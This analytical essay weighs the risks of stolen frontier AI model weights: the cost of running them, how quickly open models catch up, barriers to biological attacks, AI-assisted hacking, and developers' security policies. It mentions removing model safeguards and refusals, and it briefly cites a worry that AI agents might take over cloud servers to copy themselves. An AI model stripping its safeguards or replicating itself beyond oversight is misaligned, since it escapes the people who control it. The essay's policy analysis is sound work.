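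David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, drew the opposite conclusion from the same case. He said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that if a random Discord group could get in, the model had "already been breached by China". A state could probably have done what these amateurs did, but that isn't evidence that one did. A spy agency with access to Mythos would have had no reason to tell a reporter, so public cases are likely to involve people who talk about what they have done and have little to hide.

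## What does a thief need to run a stolen model, and how long does it stay valuable?

The amateurs who got into Mythos used Anthropic's servers. If they had stolen the weights, they would have had to buy a server that could run a frontier-size model or rent one for roughly $90 an hour. A spy agency or a ransomware gang could easily afford that. A bigger problem for the thief may be how quickly the model loses value, because free models now catch up with the best closed ones in about four to seven months.

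### The hardware

Developers rarely publish the sizes of their closed models, so the best guide is a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, most of which take up four bits (half a byte) each. Before the release, the cloud company Northflank calculated that the weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes.

A portable drive can hold that file, but to run the model at a useful speed, the weights have to be in the fast memory of AI chips. Most of K3's weights belong to 896 blocks called experts, and each token uses only 16 of them. This greatly reduces the arithmetic needed but not the memory, because the next token may need a different 16.

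Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 2.3 terabytes. Kimi K3's weights take up well over half of that, and the rest holds intermediate results for the conversations in progress. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the makers of a free program for running models, says that K3 barely fits on one such server. With Nvidia's B200 chips, which have less memory, it needs at least 16.

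The going rate in late November was $10.85 an hour for a B300 and $9.52 for a B200, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, eight B300s would cost $86.80 an hour. Spheron, a rental company, gives a similar price of $81.68 in its August price guide, *GLM-5.3 GPU Requirements*. The table uses EconoTimes' rates for K3 and Spheron's for GLM-5.3, a smaller open-weight model.

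| Model and chips | Chip memory | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on 8 B300s | 2.3 TB | $87 | $62,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 16 B200s | About 3 TB | $152 | $110,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 64 B300s | 18 TB | $694 | $500,000 |
| GLM-5.3, compressed | At least 0.4 TB | $11 | $8,000 |

Compression here means storing each weight in fewer bits, usually at some cost in quality.

A small team could do a lot of work with either of the first two setups. In vLLM's test on 16 B300 chips, K3 wrote 118 tokens a second for one user, or roughly 90 English words. The speed rose to 370 tokens a second when a small helper model guessed the next few tokens and K3 checked them all at once. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set-up guide, describes a system of 16 B200 chips that handled up to 56 sessions at a time. Five people could each keep about ten AI agents busy on such a system for around $3,700 a day.

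Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a commercial service, though the model can run on fewer. A 64-chip setup costs eight times as much as the smallest one but leaves roughly 20 times as much memory for conversations, because all the chips can share one copy of the weights. Large operators therefore get more work for their money, which is one reason a thief would struggle to undercut the developer.

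These costs rule out few of the attackers in RAND's list. A hobbyist's $1,000 would rent eight B300s for less than 12 hours, and a skilled hacker's $10,000 would rent them for about five days. A criminal group's $1 million would last 16 months. A closed model might be much larger than K3. One three times the size would need about three times the chips, which would rent for $260 an hour, and a criminal group could still afford that.

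### Software, staff and finding the chips

The software for running K3 is free, and vLLM's announcement includes a single command that starts the model. But the set-up guide specifies driver versions and network settings, and warns that one setting on AMD's chips can corrupt the model's answers without producing an error. One experienced engineer could probably manage a single server, but a service running across many servers would need a team.

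A stolen closed model could be harder to get running. Moonshot published K3's design, and the vLLM team still had to rework part of its program to handle it. A thief who has only the weights must work out exactly how the developer's program uses them. But someone who can reach the weights can often reach the program too, and a model with a familiar design needs little extra work. For example, hobbyists were running Mistral's leaked model almost immediately.

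*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Some contributors work for Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models and so has an interest in that conclusion. The rental prices only partly support it. They would deter a teenager, but "well-resourced" has to include anyone with a few thousand dollars and a competent engineer.

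Finding chips can be harder than paying for them. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported in September that the supply of rentable chips had "gone to zero". Renting also creates a billing record, and Tech Policy Press points out that US law can reach the big cloud companies. But a state can use its own data centres instead of renting, and a criminal may be able to hijack somebody else's. *ClusterMAX 3.0* quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's warning that the newer cloud companies have "limited cybersecurity". He feared that AI agents would take over such a cloud to run more copies of themselves, but human thieves could exploit the same weakness.

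### Compared with a bomb, a laboratory and a stolen program

Making nuclear weapons material requires enrichment plants or reactors, and exporting countries control sales of the specialized parts. A group that stole the material would not need those facilities, but it would still need a workshop, rare specialists and equipment that attracts attention, none of which can be rented by the hour.

Biological work falls somewhere in between. Hospitals, universities and companies use much of the same equipment, so buying it raises less suspicion, but the work also requires living samples and people with practical laboratory skill.

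An AI server is much easier to get than either, but someone using the model for a biological attack would also need the laboratory. Easy access to servers therefore makes such an attack only slightly easier, unless the model's advice greatly reduces the skill or equipment the laboratory work requires.

Ordinary stolen software is easier to use than stolen model weights. Thousands of criminals ran cracked copies of Cobalt Strike because it worked on cheap machines, but far fewer could keep eight B300 GPUs running for a year. In this respect, comparing stolen weights to stolen software overstates the danger.

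Comparing stolen weights to ordinary stolen software understates the danger, because a model does work that people would otherwise have to do. A second copy of an accounting program is useless to someone who already has one, but a second server running a stolen model can do as much work as the first. A thief with money can keep adding servers and get the equivalent of more programmers or translators, without recruiting anyone who might talk to the police.

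### How far behind the free models are

The extra risk from a stolen model depends on how good the free models are. In 2026, several groups measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding how old a closed model has to be before the best open-weight model matches it. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists three estimates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, provides a fourth.

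| Published in 2026 | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| May (Epoch AI) | Overall, across many tests | 4 months |
| July (AISI) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September (Epoch AI) | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October (Epoch AI) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. This suggests that open models are further behind on long, independent work, though AISI regards the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

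It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI's figure has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's overall estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an older Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

Large jumps can also be hard to see in an average. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the biggest gains in hacking ability it had ever measured. It warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match those gains as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

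### Why a stolen model loses its advantage

Suppose a thief copies a model on the day of its release, and a free model matches it six months later. If the thief needs two months to get the copy running and remove its refusals, four months of advantage remain. The developer will have a better model by then, but the thief probably won't be able to build one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that people who hold a model's weights can use the model but can't improve on it, because training a better one takes far more computing power. The main exception is a rival state or company with its own researchers and chips.

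For most tasks, the thief has little advantage even during those months, because anyone can pay to use the same model on the developer's servers. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, roughly the price of one hour on eight B300s. A stolen copy is worth the trouble mainly for tasks that the developer's safeguards would block or that the user wants to keep secret. Better safeguards therefore make a copy without them more valuable to someone planning harm.

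A stolen model's extra value lasts until a free model becomes equally capable, since the free model's safeguards are also easy to remove. AISI reports that safeguards hardly interfered when it tested the hacking abilities of recent open models.

The advantage lasts longer if the developer hasn't released the model. If a developer keeps a model private for four months and free models match it six months after release, a thief who copied it at the start is ahead for ten months. Tech Jack Solutions, summarising Epoch AI's May estimate, says the real gap may exceed four months because developers keep some of their best models unpublished. While a model is private, nobody else outside the company can use it, so the thief has an advantage on harmless tasks too. Developers also keep versions without refusal training for testing, and a thief who took one could skip the fine-tuning.

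Free models may not always catch up this quickly. According to US agencies, Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. If developers blocked distillation, or governments banned the publication of dangerous models, open models would probably fall further behind and a stolen copy would keep its advantage for longer. These measures would therefore make it more important to prevent theft.

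### What falling costs change

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but less than fivefold a year two years later. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

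Roodman and Bye's figure of 13 times cheaper each year is for the cheapest model that reached each score, so newer models keep replacing older ones in their data. A stolen model doesn't get cheaper to run at that rate, because it stays the same size and needs the same memory. Its running cost falls only if chip rents fall or the software gets faster, and the rent for a B200 rose 4.7 percent in the last week of EconoTimes' data. A year after the theft, the thief could be paying many times more than a newer model would cost for the same results.

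The 13-fold figure also exaggerates how quickly harmful uses become cheaper. Both o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna run on OpenAI's servers, behind its safeguards. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that investors may be subsidising such prices, and a thief who rents chips gets no subsidy. But open-weight models are getting cheaper too. AISI compared Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, on hacking tasks that both always solved. It estimated a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro.

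Falling costs could still greatly increase how many people can use a leaked model. Whoever has the weights can compress them, or train a smaller model on the stolen model's answers and pass that on. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that trend continues, abilities that now require a rented server would be available on home computers in about a year, even without a theft.

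### A few months against many years

Weapons plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years, and highly enriched uranium lasts far longer. Nobody gives either material away, so a thief who hides some for decades still has something almost no one else can get.

Model weights don't decay. A copy that can help with a laboratory problem in 2026 will be just as helpful in 2036. The thief's advantage disappears because everyone else gets the same ability. That is a good reason to worry less about the theft, but it also means the ability is more widely available.

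Even a few months could be enough for one very harmful act, particularly in hacking, where a model can find and exploit a flaw quickly. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. Security researchers quoted in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* also think the gap gives defenders an advantage. A theft on the day of release would remove that advantage, though defenders might not have used the time well anyway, given how slowly many NHS organisations patched before WannaCry.

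A biological or nuclear plot would probably take years, and free models would catch up long before it was finished, so the theft would give the plotters the model's help about six months early. Suppose general access to an ability without safeguards creates a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic attack each year. Six months of earlier access would add about half a percentage point to the chance of an attack, while nuclear material that stayed loose for 30 years at the same yearly risk would add 26 points. If an attack would cost $4 trillion, the extra half point is still an expected loss of $20 billion. The yearly risk may well be highest in the first months, before defenders have prepared.

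## Do practical barriers still stop attackers who have a capable model?

Getting a model six months early helps attackers only if the model removes something that was stopping them. The best-documented terrorist attempt at biological weapons failed because of poor laboratory work and poor organisation. In the largest trial so far, the AI models of mid-2025 gave beginners at most modest help in a laboratory. In hacking, by contrast, a model can do much of the work itself because the work happens on computers, and cyberattacks by people using AI rose sharply in the autumn of 2026.

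### A rich cult that failed

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill people with biological weapons before its nerve gas attack in 1995. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had the largest known biological weapons programme outside a government. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

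In 1990, cult members released large amounts of their material near Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace and Narita airport. They tried again several times in 1993. No one seems to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally breathed it in.

Japanese investigators focused more on the gas attacks, which had killed people, so apparently nobody questioned the cult's leaders in detail about the biological programme until years later. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, led the research.

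Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, thinks the programme faced more than enough obstacles to make it fail. The cult probably never had a strain that could hurt anyone. Even if it had, it would have struggled to grow the strain and would almost certainly have exposed its own members first. With its crude equipment, it would then have made few other people ill.

Help with only one of these problems would not have saved the programme, because the next one would have stopped it. This is less reassuring when the help comes from a general-purpose model, because a group can ask it about each problem in turn.

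Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took Aum's failure as a sign that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many had claimed. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek is more worried. He thinks bungling explains as much of the failure as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might do better. He also points out that Aum kept trying after every failure.

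### Skill that is hard to write down

Much of what Aum lacked was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The head of the programme had trained in virology and had little practice with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig at the launch of his team's study: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." He said chemical weapons were different because someone with the right training can "follow the recipe". This may be why the cult killed people with nerve gas but failed with biological weapons.

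Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, argues that even skilled people are not enough. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she compared the American, Soviet and South African programmes with Aum's and found that success also depended on how a programme organised its work, who managed it and whether its scientists could learn from each other. Written instructions leave a lot out, so a technique usually reaches a new laboratory when someone who has mastered it moves there and shows the others.

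Secrecy makes this kind of learning harder, because people who are hiding their work can't discuss it freely. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book with her reply, discusses the Soviet bioweapons programme. For its last 20 years the programme was illegal under a treaty the country had signed. It grew enormously in that time but never produced a weapon from a genetically engineered agent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames political interference, secrecy and the way the programme split projects and teams. In South Africa, by contrast, nobody interfered with the programme's director, who used its resources to enrich himself.

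She thinks Aum had unusually favourable conditions for a terrorist group, since its money and stable surroundings let it operate more like a state. A group constantly on the run would find the work even harder. But she doesn't think governments can relax. She warns that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another", and the United States and the Soviet Union did make biological weapons.

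A January 2024 interview summary by George Mason University (2024) rejected the idea that AI might lower these practical barriers, on the grounds that new tools demand new expertise to solve the problems they create. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no good evidence that the public models of the time made an attack more likely than internet access alone did, and noted that someone must still do the physical work.

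Developers became less confident in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

### Beginners at a computer

Early worries about AI and biology were based largely on exam-style tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A high score shows that a model can give the right answer, but not that a beginner could get that answer out of it, recognise it as correct and carry it out.

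Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested the first two of these in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their 57 participants had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. They used either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

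Among people who knew almost nothing about the subject, those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the beginners with models also beat experts who had only the internet. That comparison favors the beginners, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models often scored higher alone than beginners using them did, so the participants were not getting the models' best performance. Almost 90 percent of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If that was typical, a stolen model without safeguards would have helped a beginner in 2025 little more than a subscription did.

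### Beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether beginners can use this knowledge is a randomised trial of 153 people by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. Most participants were undergraduates, half of them from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

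After a four-hour lesson on using AI, the participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet. The researchers gave 77 of them the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety filters turned off, and blocked AI tools for the other 76.

Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

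Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The difference is far too small to show that AI had any effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Almost all of them had expected the models to help.

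| Share of participants who succeed | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three tasks: virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All three tasks: the researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All three tasks: superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All three tasks: actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing human cells: actual result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The virologists knew the work best but were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, and some nuclear weapon designers may have made the same mistake about building bombs.

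The models did help with parts of the work. More people with AI than without it succeeded at growing human cells, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and they got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (success became less likely) to 2.62.

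Participants with AI found the models less helpful at the end than in the second week, while those without AI became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource. That fits the idea of tacit knowledge, since a video can show how to move your hands carefully.

### How far to trust the result

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the three tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time, and it would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. The result is good evidence that chatbots did not turn beginners into virologists in 2025, but only weak evidence that AI made no difference.

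The trial's conditions were also much easier than a terrorist's. The laboratory was fully equipped, the materials were already there, and nobody had to hide. Participants did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one working process. In other ways the trial was harder, because a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and study in the evenings, which its rules forbade.

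The trial also used models that newer ones have since overtaken. Most of it ran on o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added only for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. If open-weight models are about as far behind in biology as they are in general, free models probably matched the ones in the trial by early 2026, so nobody would need to steal a model to get that level of help.

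Newer models could give better advice on which pieces and materials to order for assembling DNA. The models in the study often got this wrong, and participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. The errors came mainly from the models' inaccurate knowledge rather than participants' lack of manual skill. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since then make far fewer errors of this kind.

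After seeing the results, the forecasters still expected slow improvement. They predicted that 7 percent of people with AI would complete the three tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11 percent in 2030. These numbers may be too low, because experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast models improve on written tests. But the same forecasters had just overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory.

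### Can a model teach laboratory skill?

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper, is the main challenge to the importance of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have created a false sense of security by relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They argue that people can put much of this practical knowledge into words, and that models can already supply some of it.

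One of Brent and McKelvey's examples is Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. He learned to do something that experts might have thought required training, but it was chemistry, where Danzig thought a recipe could be enough. Breivik also recommended biological weapons in his manifesto, and Bleek says there is no evidence that he ever obtained any. His case therefore supports Danzig's distinction between chemistry and biology at least as well as it supports Brent and McKelvey's argument.

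Their other example, past efforts to write down how to produce viruses, is more relevant. If a written account can include the small details that scientists usually pass on in person, a model can learn those details and repeat them to anyone. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that such accounts are always incomplete.

The Active Site trial gives each side some support. More than half of the beginners without AI managed to grow human cells with no teacher, although this was thought to require skills learned from a mentor, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Videos and repeated practice can evidently replace much personal instruction. But fewer than one in fourteen people in either group completed all three tasks, so the barrier to the whole sequence was still high.

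### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

How much all this adds to the risk of a catastrophe is a matter of judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

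The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent. The experts raised that to 1.5 percent when asked to suppose that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If the yearly rates stayed constant, the risk over a decade would be about 3 percent in the first case and 14 percent in the second. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do this well until after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025.

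Taken literally, these answers mean the risk had already grown fivefold. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group later that year, after models had passed the test, the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 percent. The definitions differed slightly, and the later group may not have known about the test. A simpler explanation is that passing the test seemed more important when it was hypothetical than after it had happened.

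The results of the laboratory trial changed the forecasts only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. If a future trial found that 25 percent of people could complete the tasks with AI and only 5 percent without it, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7 percent. The estimated risk would rise less than the fivefold gain in laboratory success, which suggests that these forecasters see other barriers besides skill.

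As with the nuclear forecasts, the individual answers behind these medians varied widely. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The estimates include accidents such as laboratory leaks, so the risk of a deliberate attack must be lower.

In the 2025 study, the median expert thought the yearly risk would rise to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It would fall back to 0.4 percent if frontier models had to stay closed, with strong protection against misuse, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A theft would undo the protection on the stolen model, but the screening would still work because the thief would still have to get the DNA from somewhere.

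### Why hacking is different

A model helping a hacker can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again in seconds, whereas someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may wait days to find out whether a step worked. The hacker can practise on a private copy of the target's software, where mistakes have no consequences and nobody sees them, and then send the working program over the internet.

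A capable model can carry out parts of an attack itself as well as give advice. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, models completed many of the steps by themselves, and in the Hugging Face break-in, AI agents got into a real company's systems.

Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence, mostly from AI companies' security teams, that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyber operations. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents.

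The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. None of this required stolen frontier weights, so a theft might add fairly little to ordinary cybercrime. But the rise also shows how quickly criminals put a capable model to work, and they would probably adopt a better one just as fast.

The centre thought AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. That is reassuring about organisations that follow good practice, but WannaCry showed that many don't.

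The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed.

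Practical barriers may not be the reason attackers leave 98.6 percent of the flaws unused, since many of those flaws are probably in obscure programs or of no use to a criminal. A steady share of a growing total also means more attacks. At 1.4 percent, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 a year earlier. If a shortage of skilled hackers were the limit, the share should have fallen as the number of flaws doubled. Attackers seem to have kept pace, perhaps with the help of AI, although investigators don't detect every exploited flaw and some of the newest ones may not have been used yet.

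Which flaws attackers exploit also matters more than how many they exploit. One flaw in a widely used program can do more damage than a thousand in programs few people run, and WannaCry and NotPetya did most of their damage with tools from a single theft.

Attackers who have a capable model still face some practical barriers. A ransomware gang has to collect and launder its money without getting caught. An attacker who wants to damage a power station or a water plant needs to understand that site, and the operators may be able to run it by hand. These obstacles limit how much harm an attack does, but they don't stop most attacks from starting.

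### Which of the four conditions a model supplies

Allison's list helps explain why the same model could be much more useful to a hacker than to a group planning a biological attack.

| Condition | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Not supplied; very few people have it | Not supplied; many criminals already have it |
| Means | Knowledge and plans, but no materials, equipment or practised hands | Most of the technical work |
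| Opportunity | Very little; suppliers and police may notice the preparations | A good deal; the model can search for weak targets |
| Organisational capability | Some specialist advice, but little of the teamwork | Much of the work of a technical team |

A model could affect whether people act on a motive to kill, though it doesn't give them the motive. Levi found that many terrorist groups avoid operations they expect to fail. A group that believes, even wrongly, that a model has greatly improved its chances may attempt something it would once have dismissed. Aum would have made such an attempt even without that belief.

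An attacker's opportunity to build a biological weapon depends mainly on other people, such as suppliers, neighbours and the police. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers of germs because it feared that the police could trace the material. When the police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It was also lucky that when the police collected samples in 1993, after neighbours complained about a foul smell, nobody tested them until after the subway attack. A model can't remove the risk that a supplier or neighbour will become suspicious, though it might help a group to be more careful.

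Allison thought the condition terrorists lacked was organisational capability. For hacking, a model now supplies a large part of it. A few people with a rented server can run dozens of AI agents in place of programmers they would otherwise have to recruit and trust. A small gang can therefore do work that once required a large one, though people still have to choose the target and handle the money.

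In biology a model replaces people less easily, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. But it could weaken one of the barriers that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers most important. Secrecy hurts a weapons programme partly because its members can't ask outsiders for advice. A group running a capable model on its own server could ask it anything without alerting a colleague or an informer. Using a hosted model would leave a record with its developer, so a stolen or open-weight model is more useful for this purpose, even if it gives the same answers.

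A model's advice helps only attackers who follow it. Aum produced tonnes of material without evidence that it contained anything dangerous, and its leader, Asahara, restarted the programme more or less on a whim. Aum's scientists might have got advice from a model to check their work first, but the model could not have made Asahara patient or made it safe for anyone to tell him that the programme was failing.

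A trained biologist with a motive might therefore get more from a capable model than a cult of beginners would. The biologist already has the hands-on skills and, as Hong and colleagues point out, can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The model could fill gaps outside their speciality that might otherwise require accomplices. Trained biologists are far fewer than beginners, and hardly any of them want to hurt people, but a trial with undergraduates can't measure how much a model would help the few who do.

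## Do threat models for stolen weights give access too much weight?

AI companies put much more work into testing how much a model could help an attacker than into estimating how many people would attack. Their security plans mostly assume that someone who gets the weights will misuse them. This assumption is reasonable if the weights become public, because a few of the thousands of people who have them may well want to do harm. But it can greatly exaggerate the danger of an attack if one government steals the weights and keeps them secret.

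### What makes developers tighten security

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then apply stronger security. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then stop further development until it has specified good enough safeguards and security.

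Both thresholds describe what a model can do, regardless of how many people would misuse it. OpenAI expects more frequent terrorist attacks once a model reaches High in biology, but it doesn't estimate how many groups would try. It does consider intent in one of its possible safeguards, which is to give a model only to people it trusts, but a thief gets around that safeguard.

OpenAI gives practical barriers the most weight for nuclear weapons. In 2025 it moved nuclear weapons to a list of dangers that need more research, partly because a builder would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. For hacking, the threshold itself accounts for practical barriers, since it depends on whether the model can do the skilled work without a person. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began revising its safety framework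 when its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

In biology, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools that existed in 2021. A stolen model should instead be compared with the best free model, because the thief could use that without stealing anything. Suppose beginners would succeed at some harmful task 1 percent of the time with 2021 tools, 4 percent with the best free model and 5 percent with the stolen one. The stolen model adds four percentage points by OpenAI's measure but only one over the free model. A fixed baseline does have the advantage of showing the total of many small increases.

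OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the competitor.

The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asked OpenAI to state which attackers its security should and should not withstand, as Anthropic had done. Under Anthropic's earlier rules, a model needed stronger security if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. This reasoning includes the number of potential attackers, but many more people could do such harm than would ever want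 to.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that security standard had to stop (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Leaving out the attackers who are hardest to stop makes sense if the company wants a standard it can meet, but an insider who acts on principle may also be the thief most likely to publish the weights.

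Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had previously promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. It now argued that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, and that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and rules for regular "Risk Reports". Anthropic says these reports quantify the risk from its deployed models, so they would be a natural place to estimate how many people might misuse those models.

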